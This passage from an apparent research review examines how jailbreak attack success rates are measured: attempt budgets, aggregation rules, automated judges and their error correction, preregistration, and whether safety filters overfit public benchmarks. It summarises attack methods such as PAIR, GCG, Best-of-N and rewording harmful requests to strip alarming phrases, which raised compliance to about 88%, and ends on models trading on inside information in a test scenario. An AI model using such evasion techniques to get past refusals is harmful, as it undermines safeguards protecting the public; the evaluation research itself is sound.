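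The method tends to underestimate the risk because it treats a prompt with no successes so far as one that can never succeed. Suppose p is 0.005. There is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the method would then estimate both p and the risk as zero. Yet the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is over 99%.

Feng and colleagues instead fit a curve, called a beta distribution, to the spread of p over all the prompts together. For large numbers of attempts N, this gives

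ASR ≈ 1 − cN^(−α),

where c and α depend on the shape of the spread. The share of goals that have held out so far shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold. If α is 0.4, for instance, about 40% of the goals that survived the first hundred attempts will also survive the first thousand. With this approach the average error fell from 12 points to 1.7. The fitted values hold only for one combination of prompts, attack, target and judge, so a team would have to estimate them afresh each time.

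Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. Attempts in PAIR and similar attacks are not, so the only safe option is to measure the ASR at the budget of interest.

Choosing that budget is harder. He and colleagues count calls to the target model, partly because companies limit the rate of requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. But someone who has downloaded an open model can query it without such limits. Attacks also use other resources. One attack in the comparison reached a 98.7% success rate with only about four calls to the target on average, but it made many calls to the model that wrote its prompts. PAIR needed more calls to the target and far fewer to its own model. Other researchers add up all the computation, which is hard to estimate for a commercial model. Giving attacks the same budget in one unit will usually give them different budgets in another,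 and the right unit depends on the attacker in the threat model.

The US government's AI Safety Institute also found that repeating its attacks on AI agents raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases.

### The best setting, the average and the union

Attempts can also differ, as when a team runs an attack at several settings. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR with nine combinations of template and number of rewriting rounds. They argue that researchers should publish the best rate, the average, and the share of prompts on which at least one setting worked, which they call union coverage. With three rounds, the best template succeeded on 69% of the goals on Mistral-7B, and at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88%.

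An attack that disguises requests in a code produced a more extreme result. Across 36 settings on the same model and one set of 100 prompts, the best ASR was 81%, the average was 15.9%, and the union was 100%.

According to Maple and colleagues, the strongest objection to their proposal is that evaluators should report the highest rate, because it shows what an attacker can do. They reply that an attacker can also try several settings, so even the highest rate understates the danger. A developer who fixed the model only against the prompts that worked under the most successful setting would miss those that work only under other settings.

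Their reply is right about the danger but does not establish that the settings complement each other. Using three templates also triples the number of attempts. With one round, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the prompts. If those successes were independent, at least one template would succeed on 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%, of the prompts, and the actual figure was 48%. With three rounds, independence would give 93%, above the actual 88%. Repeating the best template three times would show whether variety adds anything to repetition, but Maple and colleagues do not report such a run.

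The average has a different weakness, because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Six of the 36 settings for the code attack share the most successful value of one parameter, and they average 66%. The average over all 36 is 15.9%, and adding more poor settings would lower it further. Maple and colleagues measure the gap between best and average as a fraction of the best, which is 0.80 for the full set and would be 0.19 for those six. A team could therefore make its attack look consistent or erratic by choosing the range of settings. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to list the settings they tested, which at least lets readers see this choice.

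### Does a successful prompt succeed again?

Counting a goal as achieved after one success makes sense if the attacker needs a harmful answer only once. An attacker who wants to share the prompt with others needs it to work reliably. If a prompt succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is practically 100%, but the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

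In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this second kind of rate with four attacks and five open models. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points in all eleven combinations they tested. PAIR's ASR, for example, dropped from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change, so the simpler count could still be used to tell which attack is stronger.

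However, the drop came entirely from randomness in the judge's verdicts. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed that randomness by setting the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same ASR as requiring one. The experiment shows that random variation in verdicts can inflate an ASR, but not how often a model that has complied once would comply again.

It is also unclear how many prompts the paper's results are based on. The paper mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, but its confidence intervals are calculated for 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed verdict would move the rate by ten percentage points, so the individual figures deserve less trust than the general pattern.

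Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable answers from a commercial model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time. A tester who draws one answer per prompt may get a different attack success rate the next day from the same model and prompts.

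### The same attack in different software

Two teams that count successes the same way can still get different results because of details that neither thinks worth reporting. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B in several versions that a competent researcher might have written, varying the template that formats the conversation, the model's numerical precision, and the filter on characters the attack could use. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, which gives the model its general instructions.

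They add that samples are often too small to detect differences of this size. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. Some studies use as few as 40 prompts, often taken from a larger collection, and do not explain the selection.

It may also be unclear which version of a model was tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured how often prompt-based attacks made models reveal a secret they had been told to protect. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released under the same general name, had ASRs of 4.6% and 16.1%. For open models, the ASR depended heavily on quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B from different sources had ASRs of 15% and 58%.

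Most papers do not give enough detail for a reader to tell such versions apart. Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers they could find on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Just over half concerned the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding software bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. In 53 papers (73.6%), the model was described too vaguely to identify, and none of them discussed the problem. In nearly half of the 72 papers, the authors extended their conclusions to models they had not tested.

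Every paper had at least one pitfall, fully or partly, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. The survey did not record whether papers stated the number of attempts, so its data can't establish how common the mismatch between 31% and 89% is. But if most authors omit the model version, they probably don't all describe their counting rule in full.

### What a plan would have to fix

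A preregistered plan for this kind of study would have to settle six items before the first run. For each item, the table lists one fault that preregistration would prevent and one that it would only document.

| Item | What the plan states | Fault prevented | Fault only recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The full list and the rules for exclusions | Dropping goals on which the attack failed | Requests that are not really harmful |
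| Attempts | The number per goal for each method, and what counts as one | Raising the budget until the attack looks strong | Unequal budgets for rival attacks |
| Stopping rule | When work on a goal ends | Extra attempts on the goals that held out | A rule that discards data needed for other rates |
| Settings | Model version, temperature, precision, message format, attack parameters | Presenting the best of many settings as the only one | Settings that no real user would meet |
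| Aggregation | Single attempt, at least one success, or success every time | Switching to the rule with the best result | A rule that does not fit the threat model |
| Baseline | Unaltered requests, with their own attempts and settings | Choosing a weaker baseline afterwards | One attempt for the baseline against fifty for the attack |

The faults in the third column all involve a decision that depends on the results. Adding attempts after a disappointing start is an especially tempting example, because under an at-least-once rule extra attempts can raise the ASR but never lower it. A plan that fixes the number of attempts removes this option.

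Researchers can make the mistakes in the last column without knowing the results. Huang's team could have registered its whole design, with one response for GCG and 392 for its own method, and then followed it exactly. The plan would have made the mismatch easier to spot, but it would not have improved the comparison. Maziarz's "pre-hacking" is a further risk, since someone who already knows that Best-of-N overtakes TAP somewhere between five and a hundred attempts can register the number of attempts that gives the result they want.

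The reviewers of a registered report could ask for equal budgets or a stronger baseline. To know what to look for, they can use the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues and ask the team to write down the estimand behind each of the two rates. They can then check whether anything differs besides the attack or model being compared.

A team can also report the ASR at every attempt budget up to a maximum, as He and colleagues do, so that readers can look up the result for the number of attempts they consider realistic. The team's plan could fix that maximum, name the ASR at one budget as the confirmatory result, and commit the team to publishing the rest.

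It could also promise a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a poor comparison is often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not enough. The stopping rule also affects what others can learn from the record. If testers stop working on each goal after its first success, others can work out the ASR for any smaller budget, but not how often the same prompt would have worked again.

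## How much does the choice of judge change a safety score?

The choice of judge alone can move an attack success rate by tens of percentage points. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four automated judges on the same 596 responses. Human raters had already labelled about 45% of the responses harmful. The four judges' verdicts work out to harmful rates of 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%.

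### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule. One common version searches a response for words typical of a refusal, such as "cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Another looks for "Sure" and similar signs of agreement. Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same verdict on the same text, but they ignore meaning.

A trained classifier is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples for this one task. HarmBench includes one, and Meta's Llama Guard is another. A language-model judge is an ordinary chat model given written grading instructions, like the Llama-3-70B judge in the JailbreakBench study. Human raters are slow and expensive, and sometimes disagree, but researchers usually treat their majority verdict as the truth when testing the other three.

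Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small chat models. The last column follows from Gao's figures.

| Judge | "Harmful" verdicts that were right (precision) | Harmful responses that it caught (recall) | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The classifier called too many responses harmful, while the chat models missed many harmful ones. Larger chat models might do much better, and Gao did not tune the instructions. The comparison may also favour the classifier, because its developers had used these same responses to validate it. Gao also found that putting harmless framing around a harmful answer, without changing the answer, could make the chat models reverse most of their correct verdicts.

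### Keyword rules and checklists

In *GuidedBench* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Ruixuan Huang, Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of attacks published since 2022. They write that most of the studies rely on keyword rules, but their table lists such rules for about half, usually alongside another kind of judge. The studies with language models as judges used many different ones, from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4.

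The team then wrote a checklist of what a useful answer would have to contain for each of 200 harmful requests. For a request about extorting a company, one item is whether the response explains how to make the threat. The judge only has to mark whether the response covers each item, and the score is the share of items covered.

To compare this method with others, Huang and colleagues used a language model to pick out responses that had failed in one of five obvious ways. The table shows how often each judge still counted them as successes. The rates are slightly too high because a few of these responses contained some harmful information.

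| How the response failed | No refusal words | "Sure" and similar | HarmBench instructions | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, then refused | 8% | 85% | 31% | 6% |
| Gave only general advice | 36% | 62% | 13% | 9% |
| Repeated the request in other words | 88% | 34% | 64% | 5% |
| Produced garbled text | 74% | 45% | 36% | 4% |
| Answered a different question | 73% | 66% | 22% | 7% |

Such errors can change which attack looks strongest. Among attacks that need only the target's text output, the refusal-word rule produced almost the reverse of the checklist's ranking. The language-model judges ranked the attacks in broadly similar orders, but they tended to mark answers with disclaimers or an educational tone as harmless, and PAIR's prompts often lead to such answers.

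The best attack scored about 30% with the checklists, although earlier reports gave some of the tested methods success rates above 90%. Part of that drop comes from changes in the scoring and the requests, rather than from earlier judging errors. An answer that covers half the items scores 50% on a checklist but might count as a full success under another scoring method, so the two scores measure different things. The team had also selected and rewritten the requests so that the target models would refuse them without an attack.

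Checklists made the judges more consistent. When three language models graded the same responses, the team calculated that the variance between their scores was at least 76% lower with checklists than with the other methods. Part of this reduction may come from averaging about four yes-or-no answers, which smooths out individual disagreements. On a sample of 700 responses, the main judge model agreed with two human experts 97% and 95% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. But when most attacks fail, two judges can agree often just by answering "no" in nearly every case.

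### Twelve versions of the same instructions

After choosing a language model as its judge, a team still has to write the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of these instructions matters. Six target models each gave one response to each of HarmBench's 400 text requests, and one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded every response under twelve prompts.

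All twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the requested behaviour. Half required the judge to break a response into separate claims and check each one, and half called for a verdict on the response as a whole. Half cast the judge as an experienced safety expert, and half gave it no role. Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three different ways.

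| Target model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest | Largest change from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 14 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 11 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 points |

Rewording the prompt, a change few researchers would think worth reporting, mattered more than the deliberate differences in method. On average, asking for a verdict on the whole response raised the rate by about three points, and leaving out the expert role raised it by one or two. But DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% when the judge's instructions were to "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when they were to "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

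DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. The middle of the ranking was less stable. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under every claim-by-claim prompt, but Claude looked slightly less safe under two of the whole-response prompts. MiniMax M2's position as the safest model is also less certain than this suggests. Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests to test how much the rankings depended on them, and in about half of the samples the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 changed from one prompt to another.

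Most of the variation came from copyright requests, whose rate moved by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts. The rate for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, moved by 5.4 points, and the judge found nothing harmful in the harassment category under any prompt. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench's text set, so they can account for about ten of the twelve points by which the six models' average rate moved. Wording had a much smaller effect on the more dangerous categories, but the effect was sometimes large relative to the category's average rate. For example, the rate for chemical and biological requests averaged 5.5% and moved by 4.3 points.

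Judges may disagree about copyright because people do too, for instance over whether a close paraphrase counts as copying. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar contrast when six language models judged whether responses were safe. The judges agreed fairly well about violence, crime and similar topics. On automated decisions and on advice in regulated fields such as finance, two judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time in English, which is no more than chance would produce when most verdicts are "safe". One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of these responses as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. This is a disagreement about what "safe" means, which better wording would settle only if someone first chose a definition.

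Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the prompts produce different results but not which one is most accurate. One of the six models was also the judge, so it graded its own answers.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

A judge can make two equally unsafe systems look different even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR), which Gao calls recall, is the share of harmful responses the judge marks as harmful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it marks as harmful.

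Suppose that each goal gets one attempt and that a share α of the responses is truly harmful. The judge correctly flags TPR × α of all responses. The remaining share, 1 − α, is harmless, and the judge wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α). The expected attack success rate is the sum of the two:

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If two systems both have a true rate of 50%, the judge can be 80% accurate on both with different error rates. On the first system's responses, a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 mean that it labels 76% of the harmful responses and 84% of the harmless ones correctly. On the second system's responses, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 mean that it labels 90% of the harmful responses and 70% of the harmless ones correctly.

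- First system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%
- Second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

The second system appears to be 14 points less safe, and testing more prompts would make this false difference look more certain. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which both a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual safe responses for compliance. They rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks. For example, attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may produce confused answers that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

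False positives inflate ASR more when a single flagged response in many attempts counts as a success. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, a hundred attempts per goal will produce at least one false success on 63% of goals (1 − 0.99^100), assuming independent errors. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks they tested, but the lowest once they accounted for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

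The paper's title refers to the finding that four established judges did only slightly better than chance when compared with human labels. But the human raters saw only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the judges' accuracy across all responses would be higher.

### Fixing the judge in advance

A preregistered plan can name the judge model and its version, give its full instructions and set the temperature. The team then couldn't try twelve judge prompts and report only the one that makes its attack look strongest or its model safest.

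The plan also needs a rule for missing verdicts. In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of the judge's outputs were unreadable, and the main analysis left them out. In the *GuidedBench* study, GPT-4o refused to grade 2.4% of responses, and Huang and colleagues gave those responses the top score. GPT-4o-mini refused 5.5%, over the team's 5% limit, so they dropped it as a judge. Other teams could reasonably have handled each of these cases differently, and could have chosen how after seeing the effect on the scores.

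Preregistering a judge does not correct its errors. A team that registered the judge from the example above would still report 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

Teams can reduce the bias by choosing the judge on labelled responses before they run the main experiment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) did this by comparing six candidates, including keyword rules, trained classifiers and versions of GPT-4, on 100 labelled responses. It chose Llama Guard because it had the lowest false-positive rate. That rate was a rough estimate, since only about half of the responses were harmless, and a judge with few false positives may still miss a lot of harm, as Gao's chat models did.

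### Reporting a range over judges

Zhang suggests that benchmarks could report the range of results over several judge prompts, similar to a multiverse analysis. Readers would then see that DeepSeek V3's rate depends heavily on the judge prompt's wording, while GPT-4.1's hardly changes. A conclusion that holds under every prompt, such as DeepSeek V3 having the highest rate of the six, deserves more trust than one that holds under only some.

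The range of rates across judges may not contain the true rate. Gao's three chat-model judges gave rates from 3% to 36%, while the human figure was 45%. Adding the classifier raises the top of the range to 53%, so it includes the human figure but is too wide to be much use. The team also chooses the judges, and can make a result look reliable by picking similar ones.

Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that their verdicts are correct. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges were almost unanimous but often wrong, and averaging the judges' scores did not bring them clearly closer to the human ratings.

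### Correcting the rate with human labels

If human raters label a sample of the responses, a team can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the ASR from 53% to 44%, very close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate of 8% is already far too low, and this correction would lower it further because precision doesn't account for the harmful responses a judge misses.

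Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that corrects both kinds of error. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system in the example, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%. For the second it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), also 50%, so the false difference between them disappears.

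The false gap disappears only if the team measures the judge's error rates separately for each system. Suppose the team pools the labels from both systems to save effort, which gives an average TPR of 0.83 and an average FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that shared error rates can even reverse a comparison. In a test on biology exam questions, a correction of this kind confidently put the wrong model ahead. The danger is greatest with a poor judge, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is then small, and this magnifies every error.

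Correcting for a poor judge's errors also takes many human labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, 200 labels, half of them on harmful responses, would give the second system's rate a margin of error of about nine points either way, even with unlimited test prompts. If the team ignored the judge and had human raters label 200 randomly chosen responses, the margin would be about seven points. With a judge whose TPR was 0.95 and FPR was 0.05, 200 labels split as before would give a margin of about three points, so the automated judge would be worth using.

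Some teams already check their judges this way. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of a defence for models that read both images and text, compared its judge with human labels and reported that the judge over-flagged 5% of responses and missed 23%. If those are percentages of the harmless and harmful responses respectively, a true harmful-response rate of 50% would appear as 41%. The labelled sample did not come from the final set of attacks, and the paper acknowledges that a fresh sample would be stronger evidence.

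Human labels also depend on the raters' instructions. Schwinn and colleagues told raters to count a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its malicious code would not run or the steps it gave would fail. *GuidedBench* scores responses against checklists of specific content that an attacker could use. A response that tries to comply but is useless could therefore count as a success in one study and score zero in the other, without any rater making a mistake. A plan that relies on human labels has to include the raters' instructions as well as the judge's.

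## Have models and filters been overfitted to public safety benchmarks?

Models and filters may have been overfitted to public safety benchmarks, but the evidence so far does not establish it. Some safety filters, models that screen prompts before a chatbot answers them, catch far fewer harmful prompts in new collections than in published ones. Chat models that refuse almost everything in a public benchmark often comply when someone rewords the requests. Overfitting would produce gaps like these, but so would harder new prompts, and the studies with the largest gaps did not rule out the second explanation.

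### Three causes of a gap

Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the harmful prompts in a public benchmark but only 60% of those in a new set. Its developers may have tested many versions on the benchmark and kept whichever scored best, so that part of the 90% reflects quirks of those particular prompts. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if no test prompt enters the training data. The developer who kept the luckiest of twelve useless filter adjustments overfitted in this way on a small scale.

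Contamination is a more direct form of overfitting, because the filter has already trained on the test prompts. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks of general ability and found that some base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete test questions and their reference answers. Giving these items no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking.

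A harmful request that leaks from a safety benchmark into training data could raise or lower a model's safety score, whereas a leaked exam question normally raises a model's score. The model learns to refuse the request if the training data pairs it with a refusal, but may learn to comply if the data contains a research paper that quotes a successful attack.

The remaining possibility is that the new prompts are harder, or differ in some other way that affects the filter's performance. The filter then has a real weakness, but its score on the old benchmark accurately measured how it handles the kind of prompts in that benchmark. Fresh prompts of that kind would not reveal the weakness, so the benchmark would need more varied prompts.

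### What happened when researchers rebuilt image tests

Machine learning researchers worried about this problem long before there were safety benchmarks. For almost a decade they had compared image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and many had tuned their models on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both test sets by following the original procedures. They drew images from the same sources and, for ImageNet, from a similar period. Two graduate students on the team labelled the new CIFAR-10 images, as students had for the original, and paid online workers labelled the new ImageNet images under the original instructions.

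All the classifiers did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is a model's error rate on the old test set S, and L_D is its error rate on the population of images that S represents. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test set. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which covers everything from mild tuning on the test set to training on it. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder or different. The third is sampling error, which with 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point either way, too small to explain the drop.

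The first two brackets can't be separated for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from different years. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more accuracy than older models on new images. They lost slightly less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. The rankings also stayed almost the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates.

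However, whether the later models lost less depends on how the loss is measured. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy and the weakest lost 12.5. But the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The stable rankings are stronger evidence that tuning had produced real progress, because they are the same under either measure.

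A second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), avoided the distribution gap by using results from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see only their public scores until the competition ends, and the private scores decide the winner. If the division is random, the two parts are equally hard, so any systematic difference between the scores should come from adaptive overfitting. The study compared the scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of it. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later study of the platform, also found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, with some large exceptions.

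This is only partly reassuring for safety benchmarks, which are far smaller. Of the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had about 249,000 public test examples, whereas JailbreakBench has 100 harmful goals and HarmBench has 400 text requests. Three of the 34 had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One of them had not divided its test set randomly, another had only 90 public examples, and the third had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Kaggle also keeps the answers secret, while anyone can download a public safety benchmark and train a model to refuse every request in it.

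### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

The largest reported gap between a safety filter's accuracy on public and new prompts comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten openly available filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points. Young says Qwen3Guard's drop is consistent with severe overfitting and possibly with contamination, but acknowledges that a difference between the two sets of prompts could also explain it.

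One such difference, the share of harmless prompts, is easy to correct for. By the paper's category counts, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. The accuracies cover harmful and harmless prompts together, so a filter that lets nearly everything through will do much better on the public set for that reason alone. The last two columns of the table, calculated from Young's published accuracies, count only the harmful prompts. The final column gives ranges mainly because the paper does not report how the filters did on the ten harmless new prompts.

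| Filter | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–48% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
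| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B appeared to lose 26 points on the new prompts, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's gap also nearly disappears. Qwen3Guard's gap is still more than 50 points, so the mixture explains some of the smaller gaps but not the largest.

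The sources listed in the paper add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The harmful prompts come to 935 in both cases, so the discrepancy seems to be in the harmless ones and should have little effect on the last two columns. The comparison of public and new prompts also leaves out one of the ten filters, a community version of LlamaGuard.

A more serious problem is that Young wrote the new prompts in a different style. A typical public prompt asks for a script that takes over someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the vendor database. Another asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access. Many readers would call that last question harmless, and a filter may be right to let it through. The people who labelled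 the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but they may all have applied a stricter standard than the filters' developers intended.

The results on the public prompts suggest that a prompt's style strongly affects whether filters catch it. The filters' average error rate ranged from 9% to 28% across the categories of JailbreakBench, whose harmful goals are stated bluntly. It was 55% and 57% on two public collections of jailbreak prompts, which disguise the request, although some of those prompts had been circulating since 2022. If publication alone made prompts easy to catch, the filters should have done well on these collections too.

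Qwen3Guard caught more of the public harmful prompts than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (about 90% to 82%) but fewer of the new ones, which does fit overfitting. Both filters let through about the same share of harmless prompts, so the reversal does not come from one of them blocking more of everything. Models rarely changed rank like this on the rebuilt image tests. But the gap between the two filters on the new prompts is only a little over twice its standard error, and Young chose attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, which may by chance have favored one filter.

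### Near-duplicates and alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that many of AdvBench's 520 prompts repeat one another. They used a language model to score how similar the prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% had a near-copy with a similarity of at least 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16% for the same threshold.

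Golchin and Wetter kept one AdvBench prompt from each group of near-copies, which left 207. A model that learns to refuse one request for a guide to identity theft will probably refuse the others, so the benchmark provides about as much information as a set less than half its size. The Kaggle competition with 4,000 recordings of seven people had the same weakness. A small effective test set makes adaptive overfitting easier because each score that developers see depends more on luck.

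Golchin and Wetter also noticed that phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught" make the purpose of the requests obvious. They had a language model rewrite the requests without such wording but with the same harmful aim, and gave both versions to ten models. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Collection | Distinct requests | ASR, original wording | ASR, reworded |
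|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Every model complied with most of the reworded requests. GPT-4o, for example, complied with none of the original AdvBench requests but 81% of the reworded ones. The lowest attack success rate on reworded requests was 70.5%, for GLM 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on HarmBench.

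The two columns were measured slightly differently. For the original requests, the judge rated only how unsafe the response was. For the reworded ones, it also rated whether the response would be of practical use, and compared the response with a written statement of the original aim. GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the responses. But almost all the unsafe responses were also rated as practically useful, and the difference in grading instructions is unlikely to explain a jump of 70 or 80 points.

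The jump shows that a low ASR on these benchmarks is very weak evidence of how a model will respond to a disguised request, but it does not show that anyone overfitted a model to them. The rewriting also changed the setting of many requests, and a rewording that gets past a model's refusals is an attack. The experiment therefore compares attacks with unmodified requests, and one would expect a large gap even for a model whose developers had never heard of AdvBench.

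Golchin and Wetter developed their rewriting on the other two collections, and it worked just as well on StrongREJECT, even after they removed the 25 requests that came directly from AdvBench. This suggests that the models' weakness is not tied to particular test items. They suspect that developers' training data and internal tests rely on the same alarming words. If so, developers have fitted their models to a style of request that the benchmarks share, rather than to the requests themselves. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it without seeing the training data.

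### A published scenario that made models behave worse

The Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes models looking less safe on the published wording of a test than on rewordings of it, whereas a model that had memorised the test should look safest on the published wording. The foundation took a scenario from a November 2023 paper in which a model has the opportunity to commit insider trading, and wrote 200 variants with the same meaning. Fifty each were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. It ran each variant 100 times on eight models.

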